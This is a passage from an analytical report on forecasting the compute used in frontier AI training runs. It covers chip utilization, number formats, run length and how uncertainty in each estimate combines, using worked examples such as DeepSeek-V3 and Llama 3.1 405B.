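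The same ratio looks reasonable for 2030. In Nesov's forecast, a developer with 28 GW uses 7 GW for its largest run. Limiting that run to a 5 GW site would shrink it by about 30%. If the developer wanted to use 40% of its power, or 11 GW, the same limit would shrink the run by a little over half.

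## Utilization and number format

To estimate a training run's compute from its chip count, a forecaster also needs the chips' utilization, the percentage of their rated speed that the run achieves. This percentage is hard to interpret without the rated speed it is based on, which depends on how many bits represent each number.

### Calculating utilization

Of the 6 FLOP that training takes per parameter per token, 2 run the model forward and 4 work backward to calculate the gradient. In a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count, meaning the ones a given token passes through. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is:

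**MFU = tokens per second × 6 × active parameters ÷ (chips × rated FLOP/s per chip)**

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 3.16 million a second. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so this required 7.0e17 FLOP/s. The chips' peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.9e14 FLOP/s each, or 2.0e18 in total, so model FLOP utilization (MFU) was 35%.

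The paper itself gives 38.9% and 43.7% because it also counts attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the text, which the factor of 6 leaves out. The 38.9% includes only comparisons with earlier tokens, while the 43.7% also includes comparisons with later ones, which the model doesn't use. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a formula from Google's PaLM model that adds 12 × layers × model width × text length to the FLOP per token, so attention accounts for a larger share of the computation when models train on longer texts.

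NVIDIA (2026) lists MFU as a key measure of efficiency alongside hardware FLOP utilization (HFU), which also counts repeated work. Chips often lack the memory to keep every intermediate result, so they discard some and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter, so an HFU of 40% would correspond to an MFU of 30%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which recalculating every layer cut peak memory use by about a quarter and slowed training by about a fifth.

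Some companies track utilization with counters built into the chips, a method that *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes. These counters also record repeated work, so their results are closer to HFU. A forecast of run size needs MFU, because published FLOP totals normally leave out repeated work.

### Time lost to failures and restarts

MFU usually covers only the time when training is running. Goodput is the share of a run's total duration that the chips spend on work that ends up in the final model. It excludes time spent detecting failures, restarting, and redoing work lost since the last saved copy.

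The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has unusually complete figures for both. The AI company Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 Blackwell GPUs for 21.9 days, using 16-bit arithmetic. MFU was 21% during steady training but averaged 18% over all executed steps, because the chips took a median of 34 minutes after each restart to get back to 90% of normal speed. Goodput was 77%, and multiplying it by 18% gives an MFU of about 14% for the whole run.

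The size of the model provides a check. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3e24 FLOP. At their rated speed, the chips could have done 2.6e25 FLOP in 21.9 days, so overall utilization was 13%. Using the steady 21% instead would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of 1.6.

Goodput in Reflection's run was 73% before a planned relaunch with several fixes and 92% for the final fifth of the steps. The run used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, leaving the rest as spares that handled less important work. Counting every GPU in those racks would overstate the number of chips in the run by an eighth.

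### One run at two number formats

Developers can train with 16-bit numbers or with 8-bit ones, which are less precise but double an H100's rated speed. The format affects how fast the chips can perform operations, but not how many FLOP a given model and dataset require. In tests on smaller models, DeepSeek found that 8-bit training reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%, so an 8-bit operation seems to contribute about as much to training as a 16-bit one.

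DeepSeek trained V3 in 8-bit arithmetic but calculated its MFU from the 16-bit rated speed. Each chip did 3.85e14 useful FLOP/s, which is 38.9% of the 16-bit rating and 19.5% of the 8-bit rating. Each percentage gives the correct throughput only when multiplied by the rated speed it was calculated from. The table shows how much computation 2,048 chips would do in 60 days.

| Rated speed | Utilization | Calculated FLOP |
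|---|---|---|
| 9.9e14 (16-bit) | 38.9% (16-bit) | 4.1e24 |
| 2.0e15 (8-bit) | 19.5% (8-bit) | 4.1e24 |
| 2.0e15 (8-bit) | 38.9% (16-bit) | 8.2e24 |
| 9.9e14 (16-bit) | 19.5% (8-bit) | 2.0e24 |

The last two rows are wrong by a factor of two. This mistake is easy to make because there is no standard for which speed to divide by. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) always divides by the 16-bit speed, while *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) divides by the speed of whichever format the run uses. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, avoids the problem by stating that the comparison uses 16-bit performance, to match GPT-4's training.

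### Measured values

The table compares two 2024 runs with results from 2026. The DeepSeek-V3 benchmarks come from NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). GB200 and GB300 are systems built around the B200 and B300. The Blackwell percentages use the 16-bit rating of 2.25e15 FLOP/s that Tao and colleagues list for both chips.

| Run or test | Chips | Format | Useful FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit rating | Share of 8-bit rating |
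|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,000 H100 | 16-bit | 4.0e14 | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 8-bit | 3.9e14 | 39% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 3.7e14 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 8.6e14 | 38% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 1.05e15 | 47% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 1.23e15 | 55% | 27% |
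| Olmo-core, 1.2 trillion parameters | 512 B300 | 8-bit | 8.6e14 | 38% | 19% |
| Beam, running steadily | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 4.7e14 | 21% | – |

NVIDIA's benchmarks probably show higher utilization than a typical training run, because engineers tuned each setup and forced the model to spread tokens evenly among its experts. In real training, some experts get more tokens than others, and the other chips sit idle until the busiest ones finish.

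In the two GB200 rows, switching to an 8-bit format doubles rated speed but raises useful arithmetic by only 22%. NVIDIA's results for another model, Qwen3, show almost the same gain. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on consumer GPUs, found a gain of about 50% for sufficiently large models. Tao and colleagues describe the doubling as an upper limit, because converting numbers between formats takes extra time, and communication and many smaller steps don't get twice as fast.

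This is a problem for forecasts that combine the 8-bit rating with 40% utilization, as Epoch AI's 2024 forecast and Nesov's both do. They assume 8e14 useful FLOP/s per H100e, but the H100s and H800s in the table ran at about half that in 8-bit arithmetic. The Blackwell GPUs also ran at about half, with 3.4e14 to 4.9e14 FLOP/s per H100e if each GPU counts as 2.5 H100e. At DeepSeek's measured speed, Nesov's 2026 run would be about 6e26 FLOP instead of 1.3e27.

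Leading developers may have better software than anyone has published, but a researcher at a rival of xAI said in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40% utilization. A forecaster who doesn't know the number format will therefore usually get closer by assuming 40% of 1e15 FLOP/s than 40% of 2e15 FLOP/s.

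### Whether utilization falls in larger clusters

Measured utilization doesn't fall steadily as cluster size increases. Llama 3.1 405B reached about the same utilization on 16,000 chips as DeepSeek-V3 did on 2,048, while Beam's was much lower on 6,144. Differences between the models probably hide any effect of cluster size. According to NVIDIA's report, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for Llama 3.1 405B but less than half for DeepSeek-V3, whose many small experts require more moving and sorting of data.

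The lowest MFU figure, about 11%, comes from the largest collection of chips, the roughly 500,000 GPUs xAI had at the time. The Information reports the figure from an internal memo and attributes it partly to researchers running many chips at once and then pausing to study the results. If the 11% includes idle chips, it doesn't belong in the formula, because the run fraction already accounts for chips that aren't working on the largest run.

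Failures are a clearer reason to expect losses in larger clusters. Beam's run had 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of use, or one every 4.7 hours. The worked example's 320,000 H100e would be 128,000 Blackwell GPUs. If interruptions grew in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of that size would have one about every 14 minutes. Beam took a median of 9.7 minutes just to resume training after an interruption, so if the whole job restarted each time, the larger run would spend almost no time at full speed. Developers of the largest runs have to prevent most failures or let the unaffected chips keep working.

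### Reinforcement learning

Utilization is much lower in reinforcement learning because the model spends time generating text. It generates one token at a time, and the chips have to read its parameters from memory for each one, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. The chips may also wait for other software to finish, such as a program the model has written.

Beam's largest stage of reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. For every GPU that updated the model, 3.9 to 5.4 others generated text, so 16% to 20% of the GPUs did the updates. The report doesn't give MFU for this stage, but it was 13.7% in an earlier stage on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. If the GPUs doing updates had the same MFU, utilization averaged over all the GPUs would be 2% to 3%.

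Counting the FLOP used to generate tokens raises this slightly. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for training on it. If Reflection trained on each generated token once, the total would be 3% to 4%. That is below Denain and Wu's main range of 5% to 20% but within the 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 3%, the four weeks would amount to 1.7e24 FLOP, half as much as pretraining, although they used more than twice as much GPU time.

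The right percentage therefore depends on which chips the forecaster counts. A typical pretraining figure may suit the chips that update the model, but not the whole group, which also includes the chips that generate attempts. These can even be a different type of chip. Anthropic, for instance, generates attempts on Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3, according to Chen and Patel (2026) in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*.

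### Rubin changes the ratio between formats

On Hopper and Blackwell chips, the 8-bit rating is exactly twice the 16-bit rating, so a chip equals the same number of H100e in either format. Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Rubin. A Rubin GPU with two dies is rated at 1.75e16 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, which implies about 4e15 in 16-bit. The GPU therefore equals 8.75 H100e at 8 bits but about 4 at 16 bits.

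Epoch AI converts chips using their 8-bit ratings. Someone who takes 8.75 H100e from such a count and multiplies by 1e15 FLOP/s, the H100's 16-bit speed, will overstate Rubin's 16-bit speed by a factor of 2.2. (There is a smaller discrepancy for Blackwell. The rating that Tao and colleagues list makes a B200 or B300 about 2.3 H100e, not 2.5.)

Rubin's actual gain from 8-bit training will probably be well below 4.4. If doubling the speed of some steps makes the whole process 22% faster, those steps must have taken about 36% of the time. If it makes the process 50% faster, they took two-thirds. Speeding up the same steps by a factor of 4.4 would make training 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast overall:

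**speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time + share of time ÷ 4.4)**

At 40% of its 16-bit rating, a Rubin GPU would do 1.6e15 useful FLOP/s. The speedup would raise this to between 2.2e15 and 3.3e15, or 13% to 19% of the 8-bit rating. Nesov's forecasts for 2029 and 2030 assume 40% of the 8-bit rating, so on this estimate they are two to three times too high.

Early benchmark results fit this range. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin trains models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the B300. Doubling the 1.23e15 FLOP/s in the GB300 benchmark would give about 2.5e15 FLOP/s. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks differ, and developers still have a few years to improve their software before the runs in Nesov's forecast.

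Four-bit training would widen the gap between formats further. A B300 is rated at 1.35e16 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, six times its 16-bit speed, and NVIDIA's training software already supports the format. Combining a 4-bit rating with a utilization measured against the 16-bit rating would overestimate a run's compute sixfold.

### How much error each adds

For a large pretraining run in 16-bit arithmetic, a reasonable 90% interval for utilization, counting time lost to failures, is 20% to 45%, a ratio of about 2.3. The top is slightly above Llama 3.1 405B's 40%. The bottom is above Beam's 13% because Beam was Reflection's first model of this kind and the leading developers have more practice. The interval's geometric mean is 30%, which would lower the worked example from 1e27 to about 7.5e26 FLOP.

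For an 8-bit run on Hopper or Blackwell chips, the equivalent interval is about 14% to 31% of the 8-bit rating, with the same ratio of upper to lower end. Utilization is much less certain for reinforcement learning, where Denain and Wu's two ranges have ratios of 4 and 10.

Not knowing the number format adds an interval ratio of about 1.5 for Hopper and Blackwell, because these chips do roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as much useful arithmetic at 8 bits as at 16. The ratio for Rubin is about 2. These ratios assume that the forecaster uses a lower utilization percentage with the 8-bit rating than with the 16-bit rating. Using the same percentage for both would raise the ratio to 2 for Hopper and Blackwell and to 4.4 for Rubin.

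## How long a run lasts

The last term in the formula is the length of the run. Published run lengths for the largest language models range from 15 days for GPT-3 to a little over three months.

### The trend since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 1.5. It fitted a line to the logarithm of training time for 38 models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. For notable AI models of every kind since 2010, it estimates slower growth of 1.2-fold a year.

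Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Because these factors multiply, Epoch AI calculates each one's share of the growth from its logarithm, which gives 33% for training time.

Together, the two hardware factors account for about 2.4-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports a similar figure, 2.3-fold a year, for growth in the computing power of all Nvidia chips. Longer runs therefore helped training compute grow faster than chip supply. The same analysis found that frontier training compute grew 4.8-fold a year, but would have grown only 3.2-fold if every model had trained for exactly one year on its hardware.

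The lengths of individual runs suggest that this source of growth has already ended. The table lists some of the largest language models in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Published | Training time | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1e23 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 38 days | 6.3e23 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days | 2.5e24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1e25 |
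| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0e25 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 104 days | 1.1e25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 92 days | 1.8e25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8e25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5e26 |

Training time rose sixfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and then stayed at about three months. Grok 3 used almost 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so all of that increase came from more and faster chips.

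In Epoch AI's trend, run length grows 1.4-fold a year and reaches 8.6 months in May 2027. That implies four months when Grok 3 came out and about seven and a half months in December 2026. No recent frontier run with a published length comes close to seven and a half months.

Some smaller models trained for longer. Falcon-180B took 180 days and EXAONE 4.0 took 133, though each used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. A developer with few chips can partly make up for the shortage by training for longer.

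### Known lengths from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence is thin. Epoch AI's table has only three entries from 2025, and one of them isn't a language model.

*Apertus* (2025), a report on a Swiss open model, estimates that the 70-billion-parameter version could train in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, which would take 61 days with all 4,096 GPUs running continuously. At the H100's rated speed, the run's 6.7e24 FLOP implies 32% utilization over 61 days or 21% over 90. Combining the 90-day duration with the 32% utilization would overestimate the run's compute by about half.

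Epoch AI lists the Llama 3.1 405B training run at 89 days in its table but 72 days in its scaling analysis. Using the longer figure lowers the implied utilization from 40% to about 31%.

OpenAI hasn't published the length of GPT-6 Astra's run, but its chip count gives a rough limit. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company used more than 100,000 GPUs at its site in Texas. If those were Blackwells, 100,000 of them would take 116 days to perform 1e27 FLOP at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, or about five months at 30%, and more chips would shorten the run.

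Elon Musk has said that pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model takes about two months, according to the blogger alby13 (2026). He was announcing a run in progress, so the figure isn't a measured length. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Musk announced the 10-trillion and 6-trillion-parameter runs on April 8 and that Grok 5, which he expected to come from one of them, was still unreleased on December 7. SpaceXAI also spent six to eight months rewriting its training and serving software. Treating the eight months between the announcement and the article as training time would give a run four times as long as Musk's figure.

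### The argument for a maximum length

A developer that wants to finish by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out the best starting date under the simple assumptions that the developer has a fixed budget, buys its chips when the run begins and keeps the same training method to the end.

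Suppose the run lasts L years. Starting L years before the deadline means using chips and algorithms that are L years behind those available at the deadline. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful training from the budget is proportional to:

**L × e^(−gL)**

Lengthening the run slightly adds training in proportion to 1/L, but the earlier start loses it in proportion to g. The two effects balance when:

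**L = 1 ÷ g**

g is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly improvement factors. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues used a factor of 1.32 for the computing power a dollar buys and 1.72 for algorithms. The logarithms of these factors are 0.28 and 0.54, so g was 0.82 and the best run length was 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22 years, or just under 15 months.

The algorithm figure came from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI later replaced it with an estimate for newer models, a factor of 3 a year, and raised the chip factor to 1.35:

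**1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months**

Almost all of the drop came from faster algorithmic progress. With the new chip figure alone, the best length would still have been over 14 months.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that chip performance per dollar had grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the best length for a run falls again, to 8.0 months.

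The factor for algorithms is the hardest input to estimate. Epoch AI's interval is 2 to 6, which gives run lengths from 11 months down to 5.5 at the current chip figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* relays a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which gives 6.7 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates about 3, but it measures the falling cost of running models at a given benchmark score, which is not a direct measure of how much less compute a developer needs to train one.

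*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a much higher figure. At 60-fold a year, the best run would last under three months. However, catch-up progress measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can learn from the earlier model and its outputs, so a developer at the frontier may gain much less by waiting.

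The best length is also a weak predictor of the length a developer will choose, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak and a developer with another reason to finish quickly loses little by doing so. At the current rates, a six-month run gives 96% as much useful training as one of the best length, a twelve-month run gives 91%, and even a three-month run gives 70%.

### Adding chips and changing methods during a run

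A developer can save the state of the model partway through a run and resume on a larger or newer set of chips. If budgets are rising and the developer can add chips as it buys them, it no longer has to delay the start to get a bigger budget.

In 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case with rising budgets, chips added during the run, and algorithms fixed at the start. The table gives their results and the same calculations at the current rates. As in their method, budget growth is all the growth in training compute that cheaper chips don't explain. With training compute growing fivefold a year, budgets grow by a factor of 3.4 a year.

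| What improves with time | Original inputs | Current rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, fixed budget | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Chips and algorithms, fixed budget | 14.6 months | 8.0 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget, no chips added during the run | 6.5 months | 4.4 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget, chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 6.1 months |

If developers can add chips during a run, the best run length rises from 4.4 months to 6.1, still short of the 8.0 months in the fixed-budget case. With a growing budget, most of the computing power arrives late in the run, when the algorithms chosen at the start are oldest. Epoch AI leaves rising budgets out of its 8.6-month limit, reasoning that developers can add new chips as they go. The newer 6.1-month result suggests that leaving them out makes the limit somewhat too long.

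The limit gets much longer if the developer can also update its algorithms during the run. A commenter on *The longest training run* objected that developers already save their runs regularly and can resume them with a better learning method. If every improvement could go into a run already in progress, only the chips bought at the start would become outdated, and the best length would go back up to years. In practice, a new model architecture usually requires starting again, while better data or reinforcement learning tasks can often go into an existing model.

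In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman described OpenAI's new pretrained model, code-named Spud, as a base for further training. He said its first release would be "an early version of what we have coming". Training on one base can therefore continue well past the first release, and whether those months count as part of the run depends on the rule for counting runs.

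### What developers actually optimize

The model gives developers a reason to avoid very long runs, but there is little evidence that they choose run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the model on 95 past runs. The GPUs were on average two and a half years old at the time of the run, which roughly halved the computing power per dollar. Developers also got more FLOP per dollar from longer runs, so most could have gained by training for longer.

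The same article points out two problems with the assumptions. New chips come out every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually doesn't give access to a better one. Chips also keep their value after the run, because the developer can use them for the next AI model or for customers. If a developer could rent any number of chips for any length of time, its best choice under the model would be to wait until the last moment and then rent an enormous number. It can't do this because it can only get and connect a limited number of chips.

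None of this refutes the upper bound, because the longest run in the dataset lasted six months, within all but the strictest of the limits the article tested. But other explanations would fit that fact equally well. In a comment on the article, a researcher from Epoch AI wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year to hold while chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

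Competition explains the three-month runs better than the search for the best starting date does. Epoch AI says market pressure was probably one reason OpenAI didn't train GPT-5 for longer. A rival's release can shorten a run however fast chip performance is growing.

### What run length does to the estimate

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed runs of two to nine months, an interval ratio of 4.5. For the 320,000 H100e in the worked example, that gives 6.7e26 to 3.0e27 FLOP. The known lengths of large pretraining runs would justify a narrower range, but reinforcement learning can add months, and there is much less public data on how long it takes. Beam's largest stage of reinforcement learning, for example, took longer than its pretraining. Two to nine months is therefore a reasonable 90% interval for a run that includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, with a middle value of about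 four months.

Forecasts for 2030 often depend on the long end of this range. Epoch AI calculated that a 5 GW campus could support a run of 2e29 FLOP, but only if training lasts over 300 days. In 90 days, the same campus could support a run of about 6e28 FLOP.

A longer run also makes it more important to use the fleet's size on the right date. The table shows how many times too large an estimate would be if a run finished in December and the forecaster used the developer's year-end fleet. The slower growth rate is the 2.6-fold yearly increase in computing capacity from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the faster one is OpenAI's in 2025.

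| Run length | Yearly fleet growth | Run keeps its original chips | Run grows with the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6-fold | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 4.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 months | 2.6-fold | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 9 months | 4.5-fold | 3.1 | 1.7 |

For a fixed finishing date, tripling the length of a run therefore less than triples its compute. If OpenAI's fleet grows 4.5-fold a year and each run keeps the chips it started with, a nine-month run that ends in December uses only 1.4 times as much compute as a three-month one, because the fleet was much smaller when it began.

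The ratio of 4.5 applies when the forecaster knows how many chips the run uses but not how long it lasts. If the forecaster instead knows the finishing date and works out the fleet's size for each possible starting date, the same two-to-nine-month range changes the result by a factor of only 1.9 to 3.5. The factor is 1.9 if the fleet grows quickly and the run keeps its original chips, and 3.5 if the fleet grows more slowly and the run adds chips throughout.

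## How the errors combine

The compute used in the largest training run is estimated by multiplying several uncertain estimates. Multiplying all their low ends together, and all their high ends together, gives the right range only if every estimate is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely unless the errors share a cause. To get a realistic range, a forecaster needs to know the size of each error and have some idea of which errors tend to occur together.

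### Adding errors on a logarithmic scale

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

**ln(run compute) = ln(stock) + ln(share) + ln(run fraction) + ln(rated speed) + ln(utilization) + ln(run length)**

On this scale, an estimate that is twice the true value is off by +0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and one that is half the true value is off by −0.69, so the two errors cancel if a forecaster makes both.

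The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation (σ). The variance of a sum has a term for each item and a term for each pair of items:

**variance of the sum = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ**

The correlation ρ runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if two errors tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. The covariance of errors i and j is ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, which is zero when the errors are independent, meaning that knowing one gives you no information about the other.

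Using interval ratios in this formula requires an assumption about the shape of the errors. The standard choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. In plain words, the true value is as likely to be more than double the central estimate as less than half of it, and fourfold errors are much rarer than twofold ones. A 90% interval then spans 3.29 standard deviations for every factor, so that constant drops out and the combined ratio R is:

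**(ln R)² = Σ (ln Rᵢ)² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ × ln Rᵢ × ln Rⱼ**

Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, notes that a desk calculator can replace a computer simulation when errors are lognormal. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind is a good test of this. In the simulation, Google had 2.62 million to 4.55 million H100e running, and the laboratory used 32% to 67% of them. The ratios of upper to lower bound, 1.74 and 2.09, combine to 2.5 in the formula. The simulation's interval for the laboratory's chips, 1.01 million to 2.55 million H100e, also has a ratio of 2.5.

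The theoretical reason to expect a lognormal shape is the multiplicative central limit theorem. The University of Texas at Austin's *Lognormal Distribution* summarizes it as the finding that a product of independent random variables is lognormal under fairly broad conditions. The approximation works best with many factors of similar importance, but run compute is the product of only a handful. The variance formula holds for any shape, but the conversion to a 90% interval is approximate.

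The formula also works only if every interval has the same coverage. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast gives 80% intervals, which span only 2.56 standard deviations. Raising the ratio between an 80% interval's upper and lower bounds to the power of 1.28 gives the ratio for a 90% interval, so the forecast's 50-fold range for run compute becomes about 150-fold.

### A worked example

The example uses round, illustrative ratios and treats the chips' rated speed as known.

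| Step | Interval ratio | ln of the ratio | Square of the ln |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating stock | 1.67 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Developer share | 4 | 1.39 | 1.92 |
| Run fraction | 4 | 1.39 | 1.92 |
| Utilization | 1.67 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Run length | 4.5 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| Sum | | 5.30 | 6.63 |

If the errors are independent, the combined ratio is e raised to the square root of 6.63, or about 13. If they are perfectly correlated, the logarithms add directly, and the ratio is e raised to 5.30, or about 200.

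The interval is so much narrower in the independent case because large errors rarely all fall in the same direction. Each factor has a 5% chance of exceeding the top of its interval, so the chance that five independent factors all do so is about one in three million.

### Which steps matter most

The same calculation with the ratios estimated for each step shows where the uncertainty comes from. For a run by OpenAI that starts at the end of 2026, the central values give:

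**6.4 million H100e × 17% × 1e15 FLOP/s × 30% × 4.2 months ≈ 3.6e27 FLOP**

The ratio for OpenAI's chips at that date is about 2.0, which combines 1.75 for its chips at the end of 2025 with 1.5 for growth since then. For the leading developer's run at the end of 2028, the forecaster has to multiply the world's stock of chips by the developer's share, because there is no direct estimate of the developer's chips. The ratio of 3 for the world's stock is a guess, chosen to lie between the ratios for chip production, which are 2 for one year ahead and 6 for three years ahead.

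| Step | Ratio, end of 2026 | Part of variance | Ratio, end of 2028 | Part of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chips, estimated directly | 2.0 | 7% | – | – |
| Operating stock | – | – | 3 | 13% |
| Developer share | – | – | 4 | 21% |
| Run fraction | 6 | 48% | 6 | 35% |
| Run length | 4.5 | 34% | 4.5 | 24% |
| Utilization | 2.3 | 10% | 2.3 | 7% |
| Combined | 13 | | 21 | |

For 2026, the 90% interval runs from about 1e27 to 1.3e28 FLOP, so its top is about 13 times its bottom. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the run fraction and the run length. Knowing the run fraction would cut the ratio from 13 to 6.4, while perfect data on OpenAI's chips would cut it only to 12. Small errors add little when combined with large ones. For example, not knowing whether the run uses 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic would give a ratio of 1.5 on its own, but it raises the total only from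 13.2 to 13.6.

Chip supply matters much more for 2028. The stock and the share together account for a third of the variance, so better supply forecasts would noticeably reduce the uncertainty.

### Errors that occur together

A correlation in the formula is between the forecaster's errors in two quantities, not between the quantities themselves. Chip supply and run length both rose from 2020 to 2023, but a forecaster who predicted both trends correctly would have made no error in either.

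Larger clusters tend to go with shorter runs and lower utilization, so errors in these estimates partly cancel. A developer that uses 40% of its chips for one run has a strong reason to finish quickly, while one that uses 10% can train for longer. Epoch AI also suggests that if runs stop getting longer, developers could respond by adding hardware faster, in larger clusters or at more sites. Larger clusters also lose more time to failures and communication, which tends to lower utilization. Longer runs may include more reinforcement learning, which has low utilization too.

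A boom in AI demand gives chipmakers a reason to expand and gives the leading developers money to outbid other buyers. A slump would reduce both chip supply and the leader's share of it. This fits Epoch AI's finding that leading labs have been growing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Errors in the estimates of supply and the leader's share are therefore probably positively correlated, which widens the range for the largest training run. However, a boom spread across many companies could raise supply while lowering the leader's share.

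Today's errors in measuring the world's stock and OpenAI's share of it, by contrast, are negatively correlated (about −0.6), because the share at the end of 2026 came from dividing OpenAI's chips by that stock. Treating the two errors as independent would give a ratio of 2.8 for OpenAI's chips instead of 2.0.

When chips are scarce, a developer can earn more from each one by serving customers, so it may put a smaller share of them into training. Supply and the run fraction would then be positively correlated.

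But a developer can also add chips to meet customer demand, in which case its fleet grows while the run fraction falls. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company split it roughly evenly between R&D and serving that year, after R&D took a larger share in 2024. The sign is therefore less certain for this pair than for the others.

Several steps can rely on the same estimate. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's chip sales from revenue and prices, then uses those sales to estimate both the world's stock of AI chips and how much packaging, memory and logic Nvidia consumed. If the assumed price is 10% too low, all four results for Nvidia are about 11% too high. Because they share this assumption, their agreement is not evidence that the price is right.

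Forecasts can also share inputs. Europe 2031's forecast draws heavily on the compute forecast for AI 2027, so when the two agree, they don't count as two independent estimates.

A less obvious source of shared error is that an estimated run fraction already depends on assumptions about utilization and run length. The 18% figure for GPT-6 Astra was calculated from the number of chips needed to do 1e27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. At 30% utilization, the run would have needed a third more chips, or nearly 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Combining the 18% figure with 30% utilization and 90 days would therefore underestimate the run's compute by a quarter. The central estimate for 2026 largely avoids this problem because its longer run offsets its lower utilization.

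### The example with correlations

There are too few recent runs with published details to measure these correlations, so the values in the table are guesses that show how sensitive the range is to correlation. In each row, unlisted pairs have a correlation of zero.

| Assumption | Ratio, end of 2026 | Ratio, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 13 | 21 |
| Run fraction with run length and with utilization, −0.3 each | 7.6 | 14 |
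| Chip supply with run fraction, +0.3 | 15 | 26 |
| Stock with developer share, +0.5 | – | 27 |
| All of these correlations | 9 | 22 |

The correlations of −0.3 have the largest effect because they involve the run fraction, which has the widest interval. A correlation between two narrow factors would barely change the result.

Including all the correlations leaves the 2028 range almost the same as assuming independence, because the positive and negative terms happen to cancel. They don't cancel for 2026, because a direct estimate of the developer's chips removes the positive correlation between stock and share. Assuming independence is therefore a tolerable starting point for the 2028 forecast, but it probably makes the 2026 range too wide.

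A fixed finishing date creates another negative correlation, between run length and fleet size, which lowers the effective ratio for run length from 4.5 to between 1.9 and 3.5. Using these lower values in the independent case for 2026 gives a combined ratio of 9 to 12.

### How forecasters handle dependence

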